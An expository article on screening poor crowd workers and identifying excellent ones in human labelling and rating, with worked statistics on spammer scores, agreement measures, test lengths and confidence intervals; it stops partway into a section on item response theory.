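# Screening Out Poor Crowd Workers and Identifying Good Ones in Human Rating and Labelling

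## Crowd rating and the claim that bad workers are easier to spot than good ones

Crowd rating is the practice of paying many people over the internet to label items or judge their quality. The items may be photographs that need tags, comments that may be insulting, translations, or answers from an AI system. Companies and researchers use the results to train and test machine-learning models. They seldom know the workers, so they put considerable effort into checking them. Many get the impression that it is fairly easy to tell who is doing bad work and much harder to tell who is doing the best.

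### How the work is organised

A requester is the person or organisation that posts a task and pays for it. Workers do the task, and are called raters when it involves judging quality or preference. A platform connects requesters and workers. In *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing*, a survey of 257 research papers, Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues (2018) call the most common arrangement for small jobs the marketplace model. In this model, a requester who needs many simple answers posts the task at a price, and whoever is willing takes it.

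The best-known marketplace was Amazon Mechanical Turk. Its tasks typically paid a few cents each, according to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk*. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) cites an estimate that the median worker earned $1.77 an hour. Requesters could approve a submitted answer and pay for it, or reject it and pay nothing. If they did neither within 30 days, the platform approved the work automatically, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026).

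Requesters often buy several answers to the same item and pool them, most simply by majority vote. Pooling can make the result more accurate, but one bad worker can cancel the gain. Suppose three workers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), which comes to 89.6%. Now replace one of the three with somebody who guesses at random. The majority is right if both careful workers are right (0.64), or if they split (0.32) and the guesser breaks the tie correctly (half of 0.32). That adds up to 80%, the same accuracy the requester would get by paying for one careful worker's answer.

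More refined methods weight each worker's answers by an estimate of that worker's reliability, but few people use them. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, reviewed 591 publications that introduced text datasets. Among those where pooling workers' answers was applicable, 34% reported using a majority vote, about 1% reported using a statistical weighting, and nearly half did not make clear what they had done.

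### Ways of checking workers

The crudest way to screen workers is to look only at their record, such as by admitting people with at least 1,000 accepted tasks and a 98% approval rate. Klie and colleagues found such filters in 26% of the publications with human annotators, more than any other way of choosing workers. It is unclear whether the filters help much. Klie and colleagues read a 2021 study by Jonathan Kummerfeld as showing no clear relation between these thresholds and quality, while Huang and colleagues cite the same study for the view that quality drops significantly below a 99% approval rate.

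In a qualification test, workers do a sample of the work before the paid task begins. Workers who wanted to check questions for *QuALITY* (2021), a reading-comprehension dataset, first had to read a passage of about 3,000 words and answer ten multiple-choice questions on it, two of them deliberately ambiguous. To pass, they had to get no more than one of the clear questions wrong, mark at least one of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, and mark at least half of the clear ones as clear. This test is demanding by the standards of the field, and the ambiguous questions require more than diligence. Everyone who took it got $5, and those who passed got another $5.

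Control questions, also called gold questions, are items with known answers that the requester mixes into the paid task. The answers often come from an expert who has labelled the items, and the requester counts how many each worker gets right. An attention check is a much easier item that anyone who reads it will pass, such as a line in a questionnaire that asks the reader to tick "strongly disagree". A worker who fails one probably was not reading, but the check cannot rank the workers who pass, because passing shows only that they read that line.

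Where nobody knows the right answers, requesters fall back on agreement, which is how often workers give the same answer. The raw percentage can mislead badly. Take two workers who each sort 100 comments into "fine" and "offensive", and who each call 90 of them fine. They agree that 82 are fine and that 2 are offensive, so they agree on 84%. But two people who handed out those labels blindly, in the same proportions, would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of comments. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

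kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

Zero means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so these two workers barely agree beyond chance on which comments are offensive. Krippendorff's alpha, about 0.12 here, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can also handle more than two workers, rating scales and missing ratings, which are common on crowd platforms because most workers see only some of the items.

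By Krippendorff's rule of thumb, an alpha of 0.8 or more is reliable and one below 0.667 is unreliable. Most of the alphas that Klie and colleagues collected from published datasets are below 0.667. They stress that such cut-offs are arbitrary, and that agreement shows that the labelling process is repeatable but does not show that the labels are correct. Workers who share a misunderstanding will agree closely, while thoughtful workers may disagree because an item is ambiguous.

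### Ratings that have no answer key

Much of what AI developers buy from raters is of this second kind. A rater makes a preference judgement by reading two answers to the same request and saying which is better. Developers collect many of these judgements and fit a separate model to them, the reward model, which assigns a score to any answer. Usually they fit it so that the gap between two scores matches the probability that a rater would prefer one answer to the other. They then train the AI model to produce answers that score highly. Raters' shortcuts also affect the scores. If enough raters click on the longer answer without reading either, the reward model will give long answers high scores.

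A requester can identify poor raters by including a pair in which one answer is plainly broken and seeing who picks it. It is far less obvious what question would identify the raters who are best at judging between two competent answers.

### The claim and its four premises

The claim is that, with a given budget, a requester can remove poor workers with few mistakes but cannot identify the best ones as confidently.

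"Poor" workers include spammers, whose answers are random, fixed or otherwise unrelated to the item, and people who try but get it wrong. "The best" are the small group who do better than the ordinary careful worker. The distinction matters because requesters who say they have "found good workers" have often only removed the bad ones, and by that standard everyone who passes an attention check is good. The claim should also specify a budget, since with enough expert time one could presumably rank any group of workers.

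The claim that bad workers are easier to spot than good ones could be false, and at least one published result suggests the opposite. Daniel and colleagues report a 2012 finding by Kazai and colleagues that personality traits are more useful for telling good workers from better ones than for telling good workers from bad ones. The claim rests on four premises.

1. **Poor workers differ from ordinary ones by more than the best do.** In the three-person vote above, swapping an 80% worker for a guesser costs 9.6 percentage points. Swapping the same worker for one who is right 95% of the time gains 4.8. The loss is twice the gain simply because the guesser is 30 points away from the ordinary worker and the excellent one is 15. On a task so hard that ordinary workers manage only 60%, the room is at the top: a guesser is 10 points below them and an expert could be 35 above.

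2. **Poor workers are common and the best are rare.** Huang and colleagues got 207 responses to a survey on Mechanical Turk and threw out 59 of them, more than a quarter, for spam or incompleteness, although every respondent had an approval rate of at least 97%. That count lumps unfinished forms together with spam, and they had set the bar lower than usual on purpose, so it is a loose guide to how many workers are poor. It says nothing about how many are excellent.

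3. **Tests for the low end are cheap to write and tests for the high end are not.** An attention check takes a minute. A test for the top needs questions that careful ordinary workers get wrong and whose answers the requester nevertheless knows for certain, which usually means paying experts. Even ordinary control questions are not free: Daniel and colleagues cite an argument by Oleson and colleagues from 2011 that they are very difficult and costly to produce.

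4. **There is a standard against which one can measure "good".** For a photograph of a cat there is. For two competent essays there may only be the opinion of a designated expert, or of the other raters. Klie and colleagues make a remark that bears on this: in language tasks it is sometimes impossible to name the one true label, yet it is often much more straightforward to say that a given label is wrong. If that holds for people as well as labels, a usable standard could exist at the bottom of the range and be missing at the top.

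Any one of the first three could produce the asymmetry without the other two. Even if poor workers were rare, cheap tests might still identify them more reliably than expensive tests identify the best workers. The fourth has a different role, because without some standard, "the best" has no settled meaning, and we could learn nothing about how hard the best workers are to find from failing to find them.

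### Removing a worker and refusing to pay

A requester can screen out a worker (remove them from the pool) without refusing their work (declining to accept and pay for what they have already done). Klie and colleagues advise paying removed workers for their finished work unless there is compelling evidence of fraud.

A requester should be surer before rejecting work than before screening a worker out. A worker screened out by mistake loses future tasks from that one requester, while a mistaken rejection takes away the worker's pay and lowers their approval rate, which other requesters use as a filter. This hurts newcomers most, because three rejections in 100 tasks leave a worker at 97%, below a common threshold, while three in 2,000 leave a worker at 99.85%. *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi, 2021) describes requesters who reject whole batches when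 they dislike the results, which lowers the approval rates of good and bad workers alike. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 22.4% of respondents said that a requester had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast. Some people lived on this income. Kauffman (2026) writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that she relied on the platform as a full-time job after an illness. "Few mistakes" in the claim is therefore a standard for screening out, and a test that meets it may be far too unreliable to justify withholding pay.

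Daniel and colleagues list "filter workers" and "reject workers" as separate actions for selecting people. Filtering means making sure that workers have the skills, preparation or attitude for a task. Rejecting means removing unsuitable, fake, malicious or colluding workers, whether or not they are paid. This distinction is close to the two halves of the claim, and it shows that specialists separated two jobs that a requester might treat as one. The categories overlap, though, since one example of filtering for suitable workers is a statistical method for discarding low-quality ones. Daniel and colleagues also do not compare how well the two actions succeed.

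### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the older evidence comes from Mechanical Turk. Vakharia and Lease (2013), in *Beyond AMT*, criticized research on crowd work for studying that platform almost exclusively and warned that its quirks might be shaping the conclusions. Language researchers routinely used crowd workers of some kind for years afterwards. *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021) counted 703 papers that used them, out of 6,776 at three leading conferences between 2015 and 2020.

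Vakharia and Lease note that Mechanical Turk lacked worker profiles showing skills or experience, and any means of routing a task to the people best suited to it. Requesters had few tools for finding excellent workers but many reasons to look for bad ones. Some of the apparent difficulty of finding the best workers may therefore come from the platform rather than the workers themselves.

Mechanical Turk closed on 30 September 2026, by which time AI developers had largely moved elsewhere. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* reports that AI laboratories tend to rely on specialised vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which employ vetted experts for difficult cases and judgements of quality. This claim is one sentence in a short news item, and "vetted" can mean many things. But if the vetting works even partly, the share of spammers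 in an open marketplace is a poor guide to the share among these raters, and premise 2 needs fresh evidence. The developer's remaining problem is then mostly deciding which of several hundred competent people to trust when they disagree.

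## What makes a worker poor or good

Workers can do badly for quite different reasons, and their answers may look much the same. Suppose the task is to say whether comments are offensive, yes or no. At least six kinds of worker could disappoint the requester:

- someone who answers at random
- someone who gives the same answer every time
- someone able who reads only some of the comments
- someone who reads every comment carefully but misjudges many of them
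- someone who reliably applies a stricter or looser idea of "offensive" than the requester's
- someone who knows the right answer and deliberately gives the other one

The random worker and the fixed-answer worker are both spammers. Everyone else on the list provides some information about the comments, and a few provide a lot.

### Two numbers for a yes-or-no task

Accuracy is poor at telling these people apart. Raykar and Yu, in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, use two numbers instead. Let a be the probability that a worker says yes when yes is right, and b the probability that they say no when no is right. A spammer says yes equally often whatever the right answer is, so a = 1 − b. Raykar and Yu build a score from this:

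spammer score = (a + b − 1)²

A spammer gets 0 and a perfect worker gets 1, so a low score is bad despite the score's name. A worker who always says yes has a = 1 and b = 0, which gives (1 + 0 − 1)² = 0. A careful worker with a = b = 0.8 gets 0.6² = 0.36. A systematic liar with a = b = 0.1 gets (−0.8)² = 0.64, which is higher than the careful worker's score because a requester who reverses all the liar's answers will be right 90% of the time.

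Accuracy, by contrast, depends on the mix of items. It equals a times the share of "yes" items plus b times the share of "no" items. If 90% of the items are "yes", the worker who always says yes without looking is 90% accurate and the careful worker is 80% accurate, so a requester who ranked them by accuracy would keep the wrong one. The table shows this calculation for some invented workers.

| Worker | a | b | Spammer score | Accuracy if 50% of items are "yes" | Accuracy if 90% are "yes" |
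|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Always says yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 90% |
| Careful | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 80% | 80% |
| Able, but reads only half the items | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.20 | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Reads everything, less skilled | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.20 | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Strict, says yes only when sure | 0.6 | 1 | 0.36 | 80% | 64% |
| Liar | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 10% | 10% |

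Raykar and Yu also explain the score in terms of evidence. A yes from a worker multiplies the odds that the right answer is yes by a / (1 − b), and a no multiplies them by (1 − a) / b. Both factors are 1 for a coin-flipper, and the factor for a yes is 1 for somebody who always says yes, so neither worker's answers change the odds. For the careful worker the factors are 4 and 1/4. When 90% of items are "yes", the odds start at 9 to 1, and two careful workers who independently say no bring them down to 9/16, which slightly favours no.

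The same arithmetic complicates the claim's first premise, that poor workers differ from ordinary workers more than the best workers do. A worker with a = b = 0.95 is only 15 points more accurate than the careful worker, but their yes multiplies the odds by 19, while two careful workers who agree multiply them by 16. If mistakes are independent, a majority of five careful workers is right 94.2% of the time, slightly less often than this one worker. The gap between the best workers and ordinary ones may be small and hard to detect, but a requester who could detect it would need to buy only one answer per item instead of five.

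### Bias that a requester can correct

Some workers make many mistakes that follow a pattern, and a requester who knows the pattern can undo them. *Quality Management on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Ipeirotis, Provost and Wang, 2010) calls this recoverable bias and distinguishes it from true error, which is unrecoverable. It argues that existing techniques did not separate the two and so misjudged workers.

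Ipeirotis (2011), *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, a set of lecture slides, describes a task in which workers sort websites into four classes: general audience, parental guidance, restricted and porn. One real worker marked 99.9% of the general-audience sites and 99.2% of the porn sites as general audience. If "yes" means porn, that worker's spammer score is about 0.00006.

Ipeirotis then compares a spammer who marks everything as general audience with a severe but attentive judge, whom he identifies as the chief executive of AdSafe, an advertising-safety company. The judge marks 80% of general-audience sites as parental guidance, marks all parental-guidance sites as restricted, and gets everything else right. These error rates are round numbers and are probably only illustrative. If 85% of sites are general audience and each other class makes up 5%, the spammer is wrong on 15% of sites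 and the judge on 73%.

A requester who knows the judge's habits can change every "parental guidance" label to "general audience", because the judge gives that label only to general-audience sites. The "general audience" and "porn" labels need no correction. Only "restricted" is ambiguous, since half of those sites deserve the label and half should be "parental guidance". These sites make up 10% of the total, so guessing leaves an error of 5%. The requester can't correct the spammer's labels this way, so their error stays at 15%.

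Ipeirotis turns this into a score by measuring how uncertain the true class remains after each answer. If a worker's label leaves four classes equally likely, a guess drawn from those probabilities is wrong 75% of the time. If it leaves one class at 99% and another at 1%, the guess is wrong 1.98% of the time. The quality score is 1 minus the ratio of the worker's expected misclassification cost to a spammer's. With 0.0198 for the worker and 0.75 for the spammer, the score is 1 − 0.0198/0.75, or about 0.97.

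The requester can also give some mistakes more weight than others, which Raykar and Yu concede is an advantage over their own score. An advertiser, for example, may think that letting a porn site through is far worse than blocking a harmless one. Unequal weights can change the ranking of good workers, but they can't make a spammer's answers useful. The strict worker and the careful worker in the table tie at 0.36, but a requester who mainly wants to avoid a false yes will prefer the strict one, and a requester who mainly wants to avoid a false no will prefer the careful one.

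But correcting a bias takes data, because the requester must estimate two numbers per worker for a yes-or-no task and twelve for a task with four classes, using either control questions or the agreement among workers' answers. Raykar and Yu note that many crowd workers label very few items, so they rank workers by the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the score. This is prudent, but it ranks an excellent newcomer below a decent worker with a long record.

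### Skill, effort and intention

Two workers in the table have the same a and b for different reasons, and a requester who knows only those numbers can't tell them apart. One is right on 95% of the items they read but reads only half of them and guesses at random on the rest, for an overall accuracy of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.725. The other reads every item but is less skilled. Better incentives might improve the first worker a great deal but the second hardly at all.

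Easy questions can separate less skilled workers from careless ones. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (Kurve, Miller and Kesidis, 2013) puts a worker's skill and an item's difficulty on the same scale. Honest workers almost always get an item right when it is well within their skill, and guess when it is far beyond them. On this model, less skilled workers should do well on easy items and badly on hard ones. An able worker who guesses on half the items without reading them will get about a quarter of even the easiest yes-or-no questions wrong. This is why attention checks help detect low effort but reveal very little about skill.

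Kurve and colleagues model a worker's intention separately from skill. A malicious worker, like an honest one, guesses when an item is too hard, but otherwise picks a wrong answer on purpose. Malicious workers can therefore do damage only on items they understand. A deliberately wrong answer reveals the right one only when there are two options; with four, it rules out one and leaves three. They also describe a craftier malicious worker who answers easy items correctly and lies on the harder ones, but they run experiments only with the simple kind.

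Spammers can be modelled as workers with extremely low skill, because someone who won't look at a question and someone who can't understand it give equally uninformative answers. Intention can also be hard to infer. A worker who misread the instructions and swapped the yes and no buttons has the same a and b as a liar. The requester has good reason to stop using both workers' answers as they stand, but the numbers alone are weak evidence of fraud and so a poor basis for refusing to pay.

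There is some direct evidence that some spammers could do better work. Ipeirotis's slides describe a scheme that gave workers delays and false error messages when they answered badly, and faster loading and more variety when they answered well. Most spammers soon left, but 15% began to submit good work. The slides don't give the number of workers, so the percentage is rough. Still, those workers presumably had the skill all along, and a requester who blocked them after the first bad batch would have lost some usable workers.

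### Consistency and discrimination as minimum conditions

All of these scores assume that there is a right answer. When none is available, a requester can consider what any good judge must be able to do, an approach the psychologist Hillel Einhorn took in 1974. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, argue that experts must discriminate, responding differently to cases that differ, and be consistent, treating similar cases alike. Their index divides how much a judge's ratings vary between different cases by how much they vary between repeats of the same case.

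A necessary condition for expertise can be used to screen out poor workers but not to confirm good ones, because someone who meets it may still not be an expert. A worker who gives every essay 7 out of 10 is consistent but fails to discriminate between essays. A worker who rates at random gives different essays different scores, but also gives the same essay different scores when rating it again. A requester can detect both kinds of worker without knowing how good any essay is.

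A rater who scores essays by their length always gives long essays high marks and short ones low marks, and gives the same essay the same mark every time. This rater discriminates and is perfectly consistent, so the bottom of the ratio is zero and the index is as high as it can go. An experienced teacher who reads the essays and occasionally changes a mark by a point will get a lower index. The liar from the yes-or-no task would also do well, since lying consistently requires telling the cases apart.

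Experts can be consistent and still apply different rules. Expert livestock judges who rated the breeding quality of pigs agreed closely with their own earlier ratings (an average correlation of 0.96) but much less with one another (0.50). If each pig has one correct rating, the judges' consistency did not show which of them were closest to it.

Weiss and Shanteau report two studies in which their index distinguished experts from non-experts, so it can be useful for more than identifying the worst workers. But distinguishing experts from non-experts is easier than picking the best among competent people. The index also presumably worked better because few people in those studies were following a precise but irrelevant rule, whereas crowd workers paid by the piece have a reason to look for one.

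The test can also exclude good people if the requester applies it carelessly. If the essays are all about equally good, an expert should give them similar marks and will seem not to discriminate. If two answers are nearly tied, a thoughtful rater may well prefer a different one the next day. So the requester needs some cases that plainly differ, which means knowing at least a little about the right answers after all. (The same problem affects consistency checks on preferences between AI answers.)

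### Whether quality lasts

Removing or selecting workers makes sense only if their past work predicts their future work. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) examined this in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, using millions of labels from Mechanical Turk. In one task, which ran for nine months, workers wrote short descriptions of parts of images. In two others, which ran for three months each, workers wrote questions and answers about images or checked whether other people's were right.

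Hata and colleagues followed workers who had completed at least 100 batches of a task, and counted an item as correct if a majority of other workers judged it correct. To test this measure, they checked 1,000 items by hand and agreed with the majority on 98.2%. Average accuracy changed little between the start and the end of a worker's time on a task, going from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions, from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions and answers, and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking. Individual workers' accuracy rose or fell by a little over 3 percentage points on average. Workers did get faster, and the time per check fell from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4, so speed alone is a bad reason to suspect an experienced worker of not trying.

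They then tried to predict each worker's accuracy in the last tenth of their question-and-answer batches. Guessing the overall average of 87.8% for every worker was off by 6.9 percentage points on average. Using each worker's own average from their first five batches cut the error to 3.4 points. Each batch had 14 question-and-answer pairs, so five batches gave 70 pairs and took roughly 20 minutes. An error of 3.4 points is small enough to spot a worker heading for 70% but too large to tell which of two workers at 90% and 92% is better.

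With the first 200 batches and a fitted learning curve, the error fell to 1.4 points, which might be enough to rank the better workers. But 200 batches take about 13 hours. The error is also somewhat understated, because for anyone who did fewer than about 222 batches, the first 200 include part of the last tenth of their batches.

The workers in this analysis were also unusual. All had approval rates of at least 95%, and only 128 of the 2,179 question-and-answer workers did 100 batches. Those who stayed may have done so because their work was acceptable from the start. The result is good evidence that established workers change little, but weaker evidence about people who try a task only briefly.

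Workers' accuracy could stay steady because their incentives do not change. Ipeirotis argued that if requesters pay everyone above a threshold, good workers have no reason to do better than the threshold. Hata and colleagues tested a similar idea on 1,134 workers, who judged whether descriptions matched images. Each batch of 58 judgements contained three attention checks, and a worker's rating was the share of their last 30 checks that they got right. Some workers needed a rating of 96% to have their work accepted, and others needed 70%. Within each group, only some workers could see their rating and the threshold.

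Average ratings were between 93.3% and 95.2% in all four conditions, and neither the threshold nor its visibility had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Workers who knew they needed only 70% still averaged about 94%. The conditions differed in who stayed. Of the 267 workers who could see a threshold of 96%, 200 stopped after falling below it. A stricter standard can therefore raise a pool's average quality by driving people out, even if no one's work improves.

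The checks in this experiment were deliberately obvious, such as the phrase "a very tall sailboat" attached to a picture of a woman in a white dress. They measured attention much more than skill, and most people scored so high that they had little room to improve. Hata and colleagues point out that workers also had approval rates to protect, which may have kept the 70% group honest. Some spammers reformed under Ipeirotis's scheme, which suggests that effort can change when the incentives change enough.

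Accuracy can also stay constant while the work gets worse. Hata and colleagues found that a few workers gradually settled on bland phrases that were true of almost any image. The researchers put about 7% of workers on descriptions and 2% on questions and answers in this group, using a somewhat arbitrary cut-off for how often a worker repeated the same pairs of words. These workers would pass a test of correctness indefinitely, but a requester who wanted varied, specific descriptions would consider them poor.

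Much less is known about whether quality carries over from one task to another. Kurve and colleagues warn that a worker's reputation reflects skill on past tasks and may be a poor guide in a new domain, but they do not test this. Hata and colleagues had 25 workers who did at least 100 batches of all three image tasks, but do not report whether the same people did well on each. Habits of effort plausibly carry over better than skill, since someone who clicks without reading can do so on any task, while a good judge of photographs may know nothing about medicine. If so, a record of spamming would be useful to other requesters, but a record of excellence mainly for similar work.

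## What a short test with known answers can show

An approval rating comes from other requesters' tasks, so a requester usually has to test newcomers on the task itself to learn how well they will do. The simplest test is a set of questions whose answers the requester already knows. It can catch guessers quickly but is often nearly useless for finding the best workers.

### How many questions it takes

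Suppose a worker answers each yes-or-no question correctly with probability p. On a test of n questions, the share they get right will average p, but luck will move it up or down with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). To tell a worker with accuracy p₁ from a better one with accuracy p₂, the requester sets a pass mark somewhere between the two. If the requester accepts a 5% chance of passing the weaker worker and a 5% chance of failing the stronger one, the mark must lie 1.645 standard deviations above p₁ and 1.645 below p₂, using the normal approximation. Solving for n gives:

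n = [1.645 × (√(p₁(1 − p₁)) + √(p₂(1 − p₂))) / (p₂ − p₁)]²

Telling a guesser who is right 50% of the time from a worker who is right 80% of the time takes [1.645 × (0.5 + 0.4) / 0.3]², or about 25 questions. With a pass mark of 17 out of 25, 5.4% of guessers pass and 4.7% of the better workers fail. Both rates are close to the 5% target, so the approximation is good here.

| Weaker worker | Stronger worker | Gap in points | Questions needed |
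|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 30 | 25 |
| 80% | 90% | 10 | 133 |
| 85% | 90% | 5 | 468 |
| 60% | 70% | 10 | 244 |
| 50% | 60% | 10 | 266 |
| 60% | 95% | 35 | about 12 |

If each answer costs 5 cents, testing one worker costs $1.25 with 25 questions and $23.40 with 468. Few requesters would pay $23.40 before a worker had done anything useful.

The number of questions needed depends mainly on the size of the gap in accuracy, not on whether the gap is at the top or the bottom. For equal gaps, the top takes fewer questions. Telling 80% from 90% takes 133 questions, while telling 60% from 70% takes 244, because scores vary less by luck when a worker is nearly always right. On the hard task described earlier, where ordinary workers manage only 60%, a requester could pick out a 95% expert with about a dozen questions, but would need 266 to catch a guesser.

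Poor workers differ from ordinary ones by more than the best workers do on some tasks but not others. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) describes six crowd-labelled datasets that also have reliable answers. In one of them, 2,571 workers labelled 200 images each and averaged 94.9% correct, so nobody could beat the average by more than 5.1 points. In another, 20 lay people had to tell apart animals that look alike. They averaged 65.6%, so the best of them could beat the average by as much as 34 points. A short test might well find the best people in this second group.

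A requester can also mix the test into the paid work, but then every control question takes the place of an item that needs a label. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best balance for tasks in which workers estimate a number, such as a price. In their simplest model each worker has a constant bias, which the requester estimates from k control questions and subtracts. If r workers estimate each item and their random errors have variance σ², the expected squared error of the average is:

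(σ² / r) × (1 + 1/k)

With 10 control questions per worker, the error is only 10% higher than if the requester knew every bias exactly. Further control questions can remove only that 10%, and each one reduces r. The best k is roughly the square root of the number of items each worker answers, which gives 9 control questions out of 100 items. This number rises to between 12 and 15 if workers also differ in how erratic they are. It falls if the requester estimates biases from all of a worker's answers, including those to items with unknown answers.

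By the square-root rule, a worker would have to answer more than 600 items to justify 25 control questions, and more than 17,000 to justify 133. The rule is meant for making final numerical estimates accurate, so it doesn't apply exactly to ranking people on yes-or-no items. But it suggests that a requester who uses only as many control questions as good labels require will learn far too little to rank the better workers.

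### How sure a requester can be about one worker

A pass mark treats all scores as equally trustworthy. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2013), in *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence*, argue that a requester should put a confidence interval around a worker's error rate before dismissing them. They compare a worker who gets 1 question out of 3 wrong with one who gets 10 out of 30 wrong. The best estimate of the error rate is one third for both, but the Wilson score interval, a standard formula they also use, gives a 95% interval of 6% to 79% for the first worker and 19% to 51% for the second, so the first worker could be excellent but unlucky.

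Their method doesn't need known answers. If two workers make mistakes independently on yes-or-no items, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. With error rates p₁ and p₂, their rate of agreement is therefore:

q₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Three workers give three such equations for their three unknown error rates, and these have one solution as long as everyone is right more than half the time. For example, if worker 1 agrees with each of the others on 74% of items, and workers 2 and 3 agree with each other on 68%, then their error rates are 10%, 20% and 20%. The requester can estimate the uncertainty in the agreement rates and use it to calculate the uncertainty in the error rates.

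Joglekar and colleagues checked the intervals on three real datasets, one of which had 19 Mechanical Turk workers judging whether 48 pairs of sports photographs showed the same person. In most cases, the intervals contained a worker's measured error rate at least as often as the confidence level required. They were slightly too narrow for one dataset, peer grades from an online course, but only at confidence levels below 70%.

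Some of the intervals were wide. Joglekar and colleagues rightly point out that even a coarse interval can easily separate spammers, whose error rates are near 50%, from good workers with error rates below 5%. But a coarse interval doesn't help in deciding which of two good workers is better.

The same three researchers produced narrower intervals in *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014). In a simulation with three workers and 100 tasks, the average width of a 50% interval fell from about 11 percentage points to 7. Achieving that by adding tasks would have required about two and a half times as many. But a 95% interval would still be about 20 points wide, too wide to separate an error rate of 10% from one of 20% with any confidence.

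In their 2013 paper, the researchers also simulated a requester acting on the estimates. New workers had error rates of 10%, 20% or 30%, and did 25 tasks in each of 30 rounds. After each round, the requester replaced anyone whose estimated error rate was above a threshold. A more cautious version replaced a worker only if the lower end of the interval was above it. The researchers gave a penalty of 1 point for ending a round with a worker whose error rate was 20%, 3 points for one at 30%, and 5 points for dismissing one at 10%.

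The two policies cost about the same at their best thresholds, but the cautious policy usually cost less when the threshold was badly chosen. This matters in practice because a requester seldom knows the best threshold, though the result depends partly on the large penalty for dismissing a good worker.

### Why top scorers disappoint

The number of workers of each kind also matters. Suppose 200 people take a 20-question test. Sixty are guessers who are right half the time, 130 are ordinary workers who are right 80% of the time, and 10 are excellent workers who are right 90% of the time.

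If the requester removes everyone who scores 13 or less, they will remove about 57 of the 60 guessers (94%), about 11 ordinary workers, and almost certainly none of the excellent ones. Of those removed, 83% are guessers. About ten of the 11 ordinary workers would pass another test of the same kind, so offering a second attempt would correct most of these mistakes.

If the requester instead selects everyone who scores 19 or 20, the selected group includes about 4 of the 10 excellent workers, or 39%. It also includes 9 of the 130 ordinary workers, who each have a 7% chance of scoring that high, so only 30% of the group are excellent.

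The selected workers average about 96% on the test. Their true accuracy averages 83%, so on another 20 questions they should get between 16 and 17 right, down from 19. A requester who saw this might suspect them of slacking once they had been hired. In fact nobody has changed. A high score takes some mixture of skill and luck, and only the skill carries over to the next test. (Statisticians call this regression to the mean.)

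A longer test is of limited help in finding excellent workers. With 133 questions, a requester who missed 5% of the excellent workers and wrongly selected 5% of the ordinary ones would find 9 or 10 excellent workers but also select 6 or 7 ordinary ones, so about 59% of the selected group would be excellent. With 25 questions and the same 5% error rates, about 90% of the workers removed would be guessers. The percentages differ only because the pool has six times as many guessers as excellent workers.

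The second premise, that poor workers are common and the best are rare, therefore matters a lot. If the pool had 10 guessers and 60 excellent workers, the 20-question test would still identify 94% of the guessers and 39% of the excellent workers. But only 45% of the workers removed would be guessers, while 72% of those selected would be excellent. A vendor that has already vetted its workers may have a pool more like this one, and should be more careful about removing people than about promoting them.

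In the original pool, screening out low scorers raises average accuracy from 71.5% to 80% and leaves 132 workers. Selecting only the top scorers raises it to 83% but leaves just 13. Most of the improvement comes from removing the guessers, and gaining the last 3 points requires dropping nine tenths of the remaining workers.

Li and Liu (2015), in *Cheaper and Better*, nevertheless got good results by hiring only a few top scorers. Their method gives each worker a value based on a short test, with a penalty for uncertainty. If w is the share of n yes-or-no control questions that the worker got right, the value is:

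(2w − 1)² − 4w(1 − w)/(n − 1)

On a 10-question test, a worker with 10 correct answers has a value of 1, one with 9 has 0.60, one with 8 has 0.29 and one with 7 has 0.07. The value of a group is the sum of its members' values divided by the square root of its size. If the five best candidates score 10, 9, 9, 8 and 8, the top one has a value of 1, the top two have 1.13, the top three 1.27 and the top four 1.24. The method selects the top three, because a fourth would add more noise than information.

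Li and Liu tried this on three pools of 31 to 39 workers. One pool answered general-knowledge questions, another matched technical terms to the right Wikipedia page, and the third tried to tell two species of blue bird apart. With 10 control questions, the method always selected fewer than ten workers, and their combined answers were about as accurate as those from much larger groups, or more accurate.

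This is good evidence that picking top scorers can save money. The experiments did not measure whether the workers picked were the best, and a mix of a few excellent workers and a few lucky ordinary ones can also produce very good answers. The method can pick workers who were just lucky because it applies no penalty to a perfect score, and a worker who is right 80% of the time gets 10 out of 10 about 11% of the time.

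The conditions also favoured selection. In Li and Liu's simulations, the average worker was right only about 53% of the time and abilities varied widely, so the best workers were far more accurate than the rest. In the experiments with real workers, the control questions were a random sample of the items to be labelled, so they were as hard as the work itself, whereas requesters' control questions are often much easier.

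### Why easy questions cannot find the best

Item response theory, which was developed for analysing exams, explains why this matters. Like the model by Kurve and colleagues, it puts a person's ability and a question's difficulty on the same scale. In the version with two numbers per question, the probability of a correct answer is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

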